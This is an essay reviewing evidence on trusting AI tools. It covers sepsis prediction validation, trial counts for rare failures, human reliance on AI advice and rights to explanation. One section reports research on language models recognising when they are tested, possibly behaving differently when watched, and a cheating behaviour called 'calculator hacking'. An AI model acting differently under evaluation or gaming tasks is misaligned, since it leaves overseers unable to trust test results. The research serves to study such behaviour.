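Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many American hospitals use software that warns staff about patients at risk. Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released one such model in 2018. Epic had developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) then tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

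Epic's documentation listed an AUC (area under the curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. At Michigan Medicine, the AUC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that, at the hospital's alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. It identified only 7% of the septic patients whom clinicians had missed, the patients for whom an alert matters most.

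In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not what matters to patients. So the 405,000 encounters were evidence about a slightly different question from the one doctors were asking.

Epic released a new version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. It did better than the old version at all four, but its performance varied widely between them:

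| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more cases than Emory did. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but alerts were more often correct in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. These differences remained even though every site had adjusted the model to its own past patients before using it.

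The figures also depend on what you count. In Michigan, 13% of flagged patients developed sepsis at some point in their stay, but only about one high score in 69 came within four hours of its onset. A nurse deciding whether to go to a bedside immediately needs the second figure. Both figures exclude the 30% of Michigan's septic patients who met the criteria within the first hour and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores that early.

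### How many clean trials?

Some failures are so rare that a system can have a perfect record and still fail often enough to matter. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ each time, independently. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

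300 clean trials rule out only error rates above about 1%. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials if one fails. A company whose agent sends 20,000 payments a month might want a much lower error rate than that, since 1 in 10,000 means two wrong payments a month. If each trial is an eight-hour task, 30,000 trials take 27 years of running time, although many agents can work at once.

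The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Testing an agent on 600 small variations of each of 50 invoices gives 30,000 results, but we may learn little more from them than from testing the original 50 invoices.

Even a very large dataset can miss rare failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe research at OpenAI that used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They predicted in advance that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in 0.003% of conversations or more, the lowest rate they expected to be able to detect. A rate just below that would still mean almost 30,000 cases in a billion conversations.

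### Outputs that nobody can mark

Doctors usually learn eventually whether a patient had sepsis. For other outputs, people may not find out whether they were right until much later, if ever. If a model recommends one research project over another, it may take years to see whether the chosen project was worthwhile, and the rejected one may never be tried.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. There were no correct answers to compare against, so the test used the preferences of experienced researchers, who scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before discussion, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only an estimated 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. The final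 test kept only pairs of proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs and raised agreement to 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, and almost none of the others did clearly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Because there were so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, and small differences between models mean little.

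A higher score would not have solved the problem, because the score measures agreement with researchers, who can be wrong. If the whole field overlooks something important, a model that overlooks it too will score better than one that doesn't. Researchers also had clear preferences on these pairs, while a research manager would most want help with close calls. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which may be too little to form a considered opinion.

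Someone who relies on a model's judgement here can't appeal to a record of correct answers. They have to assess the model's arguments for its choice, which means doing much of the judging themselves.

### Models that recognise a test

Test results justify relying on a system only if it behaves the same way in real use. This is harder to assume for language models, because many can tell a test from a real conversation. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which were tests. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on the same scale as the sepsis model's AUC, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The trend seems to have continued. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

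Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, and a model can recognise one without behaving differently. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments suggesting that recognition and behaviour can vary partly independently. A model that recognises a test might behave better because it is being assessed, or worse because it treats a simulation as having no real consequences.

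Even 30,000 tests without a failure don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use if it may have recognized that it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model's outputs referred to being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

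One check compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports similar rates for a model called Beam, except in tests where users tried to trick it into breaking its rules. This is reassuring but incomplete, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

A better remedy is to make the tests more like real use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as it did in real use. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 84% of the time.

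The method was much worse at predicting exact rates. For one form of cheating, called "calculator hacking", the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, and the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and real use, such as imperfect copies of the tools the model works with. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, their forecasts were no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The method is still useful because, unlike that assumption, it can predict a change, but its figures are too uncertain to support a safety argument on their own.

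### What does internal evidence add?

Ferrario and Loi (2022) argue in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that explanations don't show that an AI system is reliable. People can test reliability without explanations, and a doctor who studies the explanation of a suspicious output is monitoring the system more closely rather than trusting it more. But explanations can make the combination of doctor and system more reliable.

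In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with an AI system about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The system is usually more accurate than doctors with his experience, so he hesitates to overrule it. He then looks at a map of the pixels that contributed most to its output and sees that they are far from the lesion. He concludes that the system has probably made a mistake and follows his own judgement. Patients can therefore have good reason to trust doctors who use AI, in part because those doctors don't fully trust it.

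The map can give a stronger reason to doubt the output than to trust it. If the map is accurate, important pixels far from the lesion are a good reason for doubt. Had those pixels been on the lesion, they would have shown only that the system was using the right part of the image, and its output could still have been wrong.

Ferrario and Loi also suggest that explanations are a useful substitute for evidence about how well doctors and AI perform together, because such evidence is hard to collect. The Swedish mammography trial has since provided it for radiologists on a large scale. But the trial measured averages over many radiologists, so an explanation may still help a particular doctor with a particular scan.

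The claim that explanations are inessential for assessing the system itself is less convincing. The argument is that explanations help developers find errors, but after that only the improved model's test results matter. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk is a good counterexample. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that the pattern first appeared in readable rules learned from the same data as a more accurate neural network. The researchers decided not to use the network on patients because it might have learned the same pattern and others that nobody had noticed.

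More testing on past patients could not have revealed the danger, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care. A trial that sent patients home on the model's advice would have revealed it, but only by letting some of them die. Evidence about how a model works internally is especially valuable in cases like this, where the only decisive test would harm people.

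Explaining how a system reaches its outputs can also help people decide where to use it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) discusses security software that identifies possible threats and might mistake an unarmed person for a threat. If users don't know what causes its mistakes, they can't restrict it to situations where it works well. Explaining even a few errors could suggest which groups of cases need separate track records.

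Internal evidence may be most useful for models that recognise when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in every model. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which strengthening or suppressing such internal signals changed the models' safety-related behaviour. A developer can therefore repeat a test with the signal suppressed to see whether the model still behaves well, which an ordinary test cannot show. The classifiers are far from perfect, and with current interpretability methods, suppressing one signal might leave others in place. It is therefore encouraging if the model still behaves well, but bad behaviour is a strong reason not to trust the original test.

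### How far do monitoring and local testing go?

A defender of outside evidence can reply that a hospital could test the tool on its own patients and monitor the results instead of depending on an old record. It could also choose a tool whose uncertainty is *calibrated*, meaning that about 15% of the cases it rates as 15% likely to be cancer are cancer. Huang and Grote cite researchers who consider explanations useful mainly as a sanity check and think that better data preparation and software that detects unfamiliar inputs are more efficient ways to handle shifts.

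This reply works well for the new scanner, where the tool flags about 21% of scans, compared with about 6% on the old ones. The hospital would probably notice the difference within a hundred scans, without waiting for any biopsies or knowing anything about the network.

But suppose the new scanner had left the false alarms unchanged and reduced the share of cancers the tool catches from 90% to 50%. Among the 500 women it scans in a year, the number of flags would fall from about 29 to about 27. Nobody would notice that drop, and the missed cancers might not come to light for years. Monitoring therefore reveals false alarms much better than it reveals missed cases, which are usually the more dangerous mistakes in screening.

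Calibration has the same reference class problem. If the tool attached a 13.7% chance of cancer to every flag, it would be perfectly calibrated over all the flags in the table but wrong for each kind of scanner. For the new scanner, the error would be large enough to seem to justify recalls that do more harm than good. The hospital could calibrate the tool for each scanner separately, but someone would first have to think of separating them.

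Software that detects unfamiliar inputs would probably flag images from a new scanner. It would not have helped with the pneumonia model, because the asthmatic patients would have looked just like those in the training data. Hospitals would have treated them differently, but only after the model made its prediction.

Finally, using a tool can distort the results that people monitor. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert more likely to count as correct. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small. Ideally, they would have run both versions without showing anyone the alerts, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts to care for patients.

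## Do explanations help people rely on the right outputs?

Even a thoroughly tested tool helps patients only if radiologists follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Appropriate reliance* means relying on a system when there is good reason to and not otherwise. Relying too much is *overreliance*, and too little is *underreliance*. Many researchers hoped explanations would reduce both and have tested this in dozens of experiments.

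### Switching and holding firm

The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how often people's final decisions match the AI's. This can be misleading because a radiologist who never looks at the AI's output will still agree with it about most scans. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore also uses the *switch fraction*, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. When the answer is a number, such as a price, researchers can measure how far people move towards the AI's figure, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the *weight of advice*.

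None of these measures shows whether people switched in the right cases. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had people answer a question alone, showed them the AI's answer and let them answer again. This makes it possible to calculate two rates:

$$\text{switching rate}=\frac{\text{cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases in which only the AI was right at first}}$$

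$$\text{holding-firm rate}=\frac{\text{cases in which the person kept their own right answer}}{\text{cases in which only the person was right at first}}$$

A low switching rate indicates underreliance, and a low holding-firm rate indicates overreliance.

Suppose a person and an AI separately answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 55 | 15 |
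| Person wrong | 25 | 5 |

Alone, the person scores 70 and the AI scores 80. Suppose the person never changes an answer that the AI shares, and that both rates are 60%. The person then switches in 15 of the 25 cases where only the AI was right, and holds firm in 9 of the 15 where only the person was right:

$$55+15+9=79$$

This is much better than 70, but the person would have scored 80 by copying the AI every time. The person does have some ability to tell good advice from bad, since switching equally often but at random would give a score of only about 75. To beat the AI, though, the person has to save more cases by holding firm than they lose by failing to switch:

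$$\text{holding-firm rate}\times15>(1-\text{switching rate})\times25$$

Here the person saves 9 cases and loses 10. With two more correct switches, the pair would score 81.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Not everyone uses this standard, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that there is still little research on whether the various measures are valid in different fields. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's output may also change how they behave. Schemmer and colleagues suspect it made their participants stick to their first answers.

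### Does a system's accuracy carry over to decisions?

Philosophers such as London and Krishnan think it can be right to use an opaque system if it leads to good enough results. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) argues that people who hold this view should want explanations too. In high-stakes settings, a person usually makes the final decision after seeing the AI's output. If that person ignores good outputs or accepts bad ones, a more accurate system may not lead to better decisions. Explanations could help people tell good outputs from bad ones.

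Buijsman's first piece of evidence is an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake and earned a bonus for each correct answer. Participants who saw the AI's answers without explanations went from 55.5% correct on their own to 53.9% after seeing them. The researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI, although 86% accurate overall, was wrong on half of them. Anyone who followed it every time would have scored 50%, worse than participants did alone.

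The experiment does show that participants could hardly tell good advice from bad. They switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of the cases where only the AI was right, and in about 28% of the cases where only they were right.

Buijsman also cites a 2019 study by Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, who told people how accurate a model was before they used it. People agreed with the model 81% of the time if they were told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time if they were told it was 60% accurate. Seeing how often the model was right had a somewhat larger effect. After feedback halfway through, agreement settled at about 75% if the model had been right 55% of the time, and at 85–90% if it had always been right.

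A difference of 6 percentage points between such different models understates how much people respond to accuracy figures, because they agree with a model on many cases anyway. In the 100-case example, the person and the AI agree on 60 cases from the start. Raising final agreement from 75 to 81 would mean switching to the AI's answer in 21 of the 40 disagreements instead of 15. Still, people respond much less than they should if the figures are true.

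### The recruiters and the better AI

Buijsman's third study is the best known. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), argues that a better AI can lead to worse decisions because people stop checking it. Suppose checking a job application carefully always gives the right answer, but is worth the effort only if the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI is wrong 15% of the time, recruiters check everything and make no mistakes. If it is wrong 5% of the time, they check nothing and get 5% of applications wrong.

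To test the theory, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applicants were real people, and Dell'Acqua knew their test scores but the recruiters did not. Each recruiter had one of three AI systems or none, and those with a system were told in the instructions how accurate it was.

| AI system | Accuracy of the AI alone | Recruiters' accuracy |
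|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% |
| Stronger | 85% | 74.4% |
| Near-perfect | over 99% | 84.8% |

(The last three figures in the right-hand column add Dell’Acqua's estimated effects to the accuracy of recruiters without AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, does the same for the weaker and stronger systems.)

Buijsman reports that recruiters did worse with the stronger AI than with the weaker one, but their accuracy differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The difference was only borderline significant on a second measure, which gave recruiters more credit for right answers they were confident about. Recruiters without AI spent 20 seconds on each application, and those with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer, which fits the theory. Collins points out that the instructions also described the stronger AI more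 warmly, so the wording might have made recruiters less careful.

The rest of the table is better evidence for Buijsman. An AI that was 10 points more accurate did not improve decisions. Recruiters using the near-perfect system knew it was almost always right, but they overruled it often enough to get about 15% of applications wrong.

These recruiters lost more accuracy by overruling good advice than by paying too little attention. With the stronger AI, they could have been right 85% of the time by always accepting its advice. Collins concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. That would preserve the system's accuracy without explanations, so Buijsman's argument for explanations holds only if there is a reason other than accuracy to keep a person involved.

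Overreliance can also make people's work worse. Buijsman cites a 2023 study of 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4. It helped them with creative product ideas, but on a business problem for which the model lacked important context, their answers were 23% worse than those of consultants working without it. The gap was 16% for GPT-4 users who had no training in using it, and a short training session widened it to 29%.

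### Adding explanations

People working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would do alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found this on average across 106 experiments, according to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). In another meta-analysis cited in that paper, AI advice improved people's decisions, but explaining the advice did not improve them further.

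Explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it is correct, as Bansal and colleagues found in 2021. The type of explanation also matters. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw similar examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw which features had influenced the AI, but resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation.

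Schemmer and colleagues found a more encouraging result. Half of their participants saw the hotel reviews with words highlighted by LIME, the method that fits a simple formula around a single case. Their switching rate was 38.9%, compared with 29.6% without highlights. Their holding-firm rate was slightly lower (69.5% instead of 71.9%), but that could be due to chance. The highlights seem to have reduced underreliance without clearly increasing overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned something from the highlights about spotting fake reviews. Even so, participants were not significantly more accurate with the AI than without it.

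Newer experiments use language models, which can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw one verdict based only on the photographs and another based only on the car's specifications. Half of each group also received written explanations. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time.

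| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Followed the AI when it was right | Overruled the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72.1% | 36.4% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 63.9% | 71.9% | 40.0% |
| All verdicts, explained | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% |

Explanations increased the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, because people followed correct advice more often. People showed no sign of getting better at spotting wrong advice. Every group would have done better by always agreeing with the AI.

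The separate verdicts made people more willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, but only when the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict. This agreement was no evidence that the AI was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right equally often whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Participants couldn't have known that, and outside the experiment it may be sensible to trust two sources more when they agree. Showing the separate verdicts improved accuracy by about two points only because the AI was usually right. If it had been right for half of the cars, the same changes in behaviour would have reduced accuracy by about half a point.

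In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested explanations in fact-checking and found no such effect. They gave 208 people eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its degree of certainty. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of what made the model more or less certain. The third group saw only the verdict and the certainty, restated in a sentence. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

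| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| None | 73% | 36% |

The differences between the groups could be due to chance. People in every group were about twice as likely to use a right verdict as a wrong one, and they seem to have told them apart mainly by reading the evidence. Everyone could open the two documents on which the model had based its verdict. Nearly two-thirds opened both for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people had to follow links to see the sources and did so only 22–28% of the time.

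The experiment can't show how much the documents reduced overreliance, because every group had them. Participants also didn't know where the documents came from, and some took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. Still, participants found the evidence more useful than the explanations in judging whether to use the AI. Sun, who worked on the experiment, includes it in a thesis on several forms of explanation and concludes that no single form is enough for every task.

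Explanations have worked better in a few other experiments. Buijsman cites a 2024 study by Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. People who saw bare answers relied on the chatbot more, and they kept relying on it just as much when its answers got worse.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory of why the results vary so much. It argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision to the extent that it lets them check the AI's answer. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which usually doesn't make the answer easier to check.

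Their main example comes from a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people had to decide whether there was a way through a maze. If the AI only answers "yes", you have to trust it or solve the maze yourself. If it also highlights a path, you can follow the path and see whether it crosses a wall. In many computer science problems, too, finding a solution can take extremely long but checking one is quick. With such explanations, people can score higher than either they or the AI would alone, even if the AI is worse than they are on average, because they can accept its good answers and solve the rest themselves.

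A highlighted path can confirm that a maze has a way through, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't show that there is none. A small change in the question can also make the explanation useless. If you want to know which of three exits is nearest, a highlighted path to one exit doesn't help much. Fok and Weld predict that you would need to see the shortest path to each one.

The same kind of highlighting can be helpful in one task and useless in another. If you ask where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a reliable encyclopedia is enough to confirm the answer. But if an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, you would have to read the whole review to find out that the reviewer thought the film was terrible.

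Fok and Weld sort 29 tasks from published experiments by whether the explanations let people check the AI's answers. The explanations did so in five tasks, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Together they outperformed both in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three they also did so when people saw only the AI's answers and its confidence. This pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results were published, and five successes are not many. The experiments with language models fit the theory fairly well, since fact-checkers can read the documents but used-car buyers can't easily check a price from a paragraph of reasons.

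On this theory, whether an explanation is faithful hardly matters for a single decision. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, but someone could still use that account to check the sum. A list of the model's weights would be accurate but wouldn't help them check it. Fok and Weld limit this claim to people making individual decisions. They think faithful explanations can be valuable to developers looking for faults and may help users learn over time what an AI is good at.

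A mark on a mammogram falls somewhere between the maze and the film review. It shows the radiologist where to look, which is very useful if he overlooked something he would recognise as cancer. If he looks again and the tissue still seems normal, he can't tell whether the flag is right without further tests. For tasks like predicting whether someone will commit another crime, nobody can check the answer in time, because it depends on future events.

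### Grading by outcome and by strategy

Schemmer and colleagues' two rates count reliance as a mistake whenever the AI turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld call this *outcome-graded reliance* and think it is often unfair. For example, an AI might make the same recommendation for two loan applicants with identical details, only one of whom repays the loan. A loan officer who followed the AI both times would be graded as relying on it appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, although the officer had no way to tell the applicants apart.

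They prefer *strategy-graded reliance*, under which reliance is appropriate if people follow the AI when they should expect it to do better than they would, and otherwise follow their own judgement. In the 100-case example, a person who knew only the two overall scores should copy the AI every time, and would score 80. To score higher, they would need some information about the individual case. Experienced photographers, for instance, rely on automatic exposure most of the time but override it in snow, where they know it makes mistakes. A radiologist who knows that the tool raises more false alarms on images from a new scanner can do the same.

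Strategy is the better standard for judging a radiologist who recalls a healthy woman, but Fok and Weld's definition needs a small change to cover his case. They say to follow whoever is *most likely* to be right. Acting on a flag that is probably wrong can still be worthwhile, so a good strategy must also account for how bad each mistake would be.

The distinction also affects what the experiments show. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had been told that the near-perfect AI was right more than 99% of the time, so regularly overruling it was a bad strategy as well as a source of errors. Schemmer and colleagues didn't tell their participants how accurate the AI was, so it's hard to call the participants unreasonable, even though they often failed to switch when they should have.

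Outcomes are still the best evidence of whether a strategy works, as long as there are many of them. A person can sincerely follow the rule "trust whoever is better at this" and get poor results because they overestimate their own ability, which *Knowing About Knowing* calls an illusion of competence.

### Reliance on paper and in practice

These experiments weaken the case for using internal explanations to improve decisions. Many of the explanations researchers have tested made people more willing to accept advice but no better at judging it. A hospital that adds explanations to its mammography tool could therefore end up with radiologists who are more confident but miss the same errors.

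These findings are equally a problem for the view that evidence of reliability is enough. Recruiters who knew how accurate their AI was still used it badly. A written justification might cite excellent test results and state that radiologists recall flagged patients unless they can rule out the flag. If the radiologists instead dismiss most flags they disagree with, as those observed by Lebovitz and colleagues did, the justification is wrong about how they use the AI, and the test results don't show how well patients will do.

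A hospital could estimate the switching and holding-firm rates for its own staff by recording the radiologist's first reading, the tool's output, the final decision and what later tests revealed. The estimates would be more accurate for women who were recalled than for the rest, because cancers missed at screening might take years to appear. But even rough estimates would be more informative about reliance than the tool's accuracy or the radiologists' opinion of its explanations.

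### Did the explanations explain anything?

Buijsman accepts that explanations have mostly had disappointing results in experiments. But in some of these studies, people who saw explanations were no better at predicting what the AI would do with a new case. Since understanding something normally makes you better at predicting it, he infers that the explanations didn't give people any real understanding of the system. He concludes that we can learn little from the experiments about what real understanding would do.

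This criticism of the methods is reasonable. Two quite different lending rules can receive identical SHAP scores, so it's unsurprising if people who see such scores can't predict a model's behaviour. But Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which post hoc explanations did improve people's predictions.

People don't seem to make better decisions with models they can read, which is a bigger problem for the reply. Fok and Weld cite studies that found no significant difference between decisions made with readable models and those made with post hoc explanations of opaque ones. Their theory explains this, since you can fully understand a rule that predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences without knowing whether the defendant in front of you is an exception.

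Understanding a system helps more when it reveals a reason you know is bad, as when a dermatologist sees that an AI based its output on skin far from the lesion. Fok and Weld agree that this happens but think it is rare, because AI systems often make mistakes for plausible reasons. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, and the explanation may then lead someone to reject a correct answer.

Buijsman's more positive evidence includes the maze experiment and a 2025 study by de Jong and colleagues, in which researchers designed explanations to make the AI's answers easier to check. People relied less on wrong answers and did better overall. These results support giving people explanations, but they support Fok and Weld's theory at least as much as they support the idea that people need to understand the AI.

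He also argues that explaining our decisions to one another takes a lot of effort, and we probably wouldn't bother if it didn't lead to better decisions. That seems true, but people who explain themselves can usually answer questions and point to evidence, which a list of important features can't do. Current language models can do both, so experiments in which people question the AI before deciding would test his argument more fairly than most experiments so far. Two of the five successes on Fok and Weld's list used interactive explanations.

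Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better decisions in practice, arguments from outcomes give no reason to replace it with a less accurate process that people can explain. The Swedish screening trial is good evidence of such an improvement. When a system has evidence like that, the case for explanations has to rest on something other than the accuracy of its decisions.

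## What explanation is owed to the person affected?

People affected by a decision may want an explanation for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A refused loan applicant may want to know whether to object, what to do differently and whether the bank treated her fairly. Some philosophers argue that she has a moral right to an explanation. Others think the bank owes her a justification, which it can give without knowing how its model works.

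She might also need an explanation in between these two, one that tells her which facts about her the decision depended on. The bank can often find this out by changing her data and running the model again, which is much easier than explaining the model's internals. But good reasons for refusing her can't replace this explanation, because it describes how her case was actually decided.

### Speaking up for yourself

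The best-known defence of a right to explanation is a 2022 paper by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. It rests on *informed self-advocacy*, roughly the ability to represent your own interests to institutions that make decisions about you. Huang and Grote discuss one of its cases, that of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder. He applied for low-skill service jobs through software that used a personality test, and he scored badly. The resulting lawsuit alleged that the test was irrelevant to the work and led employers to reject people with certain mental health conditions.

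To make this complaint, Behm needed to know that he would have got an interview with a better test score, but not how the software combined the score with everything else. Some of the evidence he needed, such as earlier job reports showing that his condition hadn't affected his work, couldn't come from any explanation of the software. If the employers had instead told him, truthfully, that other applicants had more experience, he would have had a good reason for the rejection but wouldn't have known that he had a case.

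Bram Vaassen, another philosopher, bases the case for explanation on personal autonomy. When opaque algorithms make life-changing decisions, people can't tell what led to the outcome, which makes it harder to shape their lives around their own goals. This argument also requires an explanation to identify what actually made the difference, because people can't plan sensibly around a false reason.

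Both arguments require someone to establish what the decision depended on, not just offer good reasons. They don't require an account of the model's internals if someone can establish this by other means.

### Being governed by rules you can recognise

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI and political power, focuses on citizens rather than applicants. Lazar argues that algorithms govern people when they determine what people may know, what they may have and what their options are. In Lazar's view, anyone who builds or uses such a system therefore owes the public an explanation that lets a reasonable person judge whether the power over them is legitimate.

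Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws on this argument but means something different by legitimacy: the widespread belief, among people subject to a power, that its use is rightful. Even accurate decisions can look arbitrary to people who can't tell why a system made them. Abiri doesn't think that every output needs an explanation of its own, and suggests three substitutes:

- stable published principles that state what the system is trying to do and what it will not do;
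- short letters of reasons, in plain language, when a decision has serious consequences;
- a predictable way to have someone look at the decision again.

To judge whether a benefits agency governs legitimately, a citizen mostly needs to know who made the rules, what they are and who can overturn a decision. The agency could provide all of this without understanding its model in detail. But the model must also follow the published rules. If the agency promises that nationality never affects a claim, someone has to check, either by altering nationality in test files or by looking inside the model. An auditor needs to see this evidence, even if the citizen doesn't.

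The two meanings of legitimacy lead to different judgments of a false letter of reasons that everyone believes. The letter could secure legitimacy in Abiri's sense, at least until someone exposed it, but it could not fulfil the duty Lazar describes, because a reasonable person can't judge the use of power from false information.

### Justifying a treatment to the patient

Chan (2023) argues in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* that doctors can't treat patients effectively, or respect their dignity and autonomy, unless they can explain their diagnoses and recommendations. A patient who refuses to believe bad news may accept it once the doctor explains the evidence. Patients also need explanations to choose between treatments, and to keep going with a treatment that makes them feel terrible.

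Chan still allows doctors to use opaque AI in two situations. One is when a patient's prospects are so poor that the potential benefits clearly outweigh the loss of an explanation. The other is when the doctor can independently confirm the result, much as a writer can see that a spellchecker is right without knowing how it works. In that case the doctor explains her own reasons to the patient, so Chan's argument requires her to give good reasons for the diagnosis but not to explain how the model reached it.

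Applied strictly, this rule would stop a radiologist from telling a woman she has cancer just because a tool flagged her scan. It probably wouldn't stop him from recalling her, since the recall is meant to get independent confirmation. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) complain that many arguments for explainability overlook this difference and treat any use of an opaque tool as if the tool were deciding alone. They reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

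Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, begin with a patient who seems to need the model's reasoning. Alice has advanced cancer and months to live, and hopes to see her granddaughter's birth in six months. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy is the better option, but an algorithm recommends palliative care. The algorithm is designed to maximise quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. Bob can't explain why it recommends palliative care, but he follows it because studies show that, on average, its recommendations lead to better results than doctors' unaided judgement.

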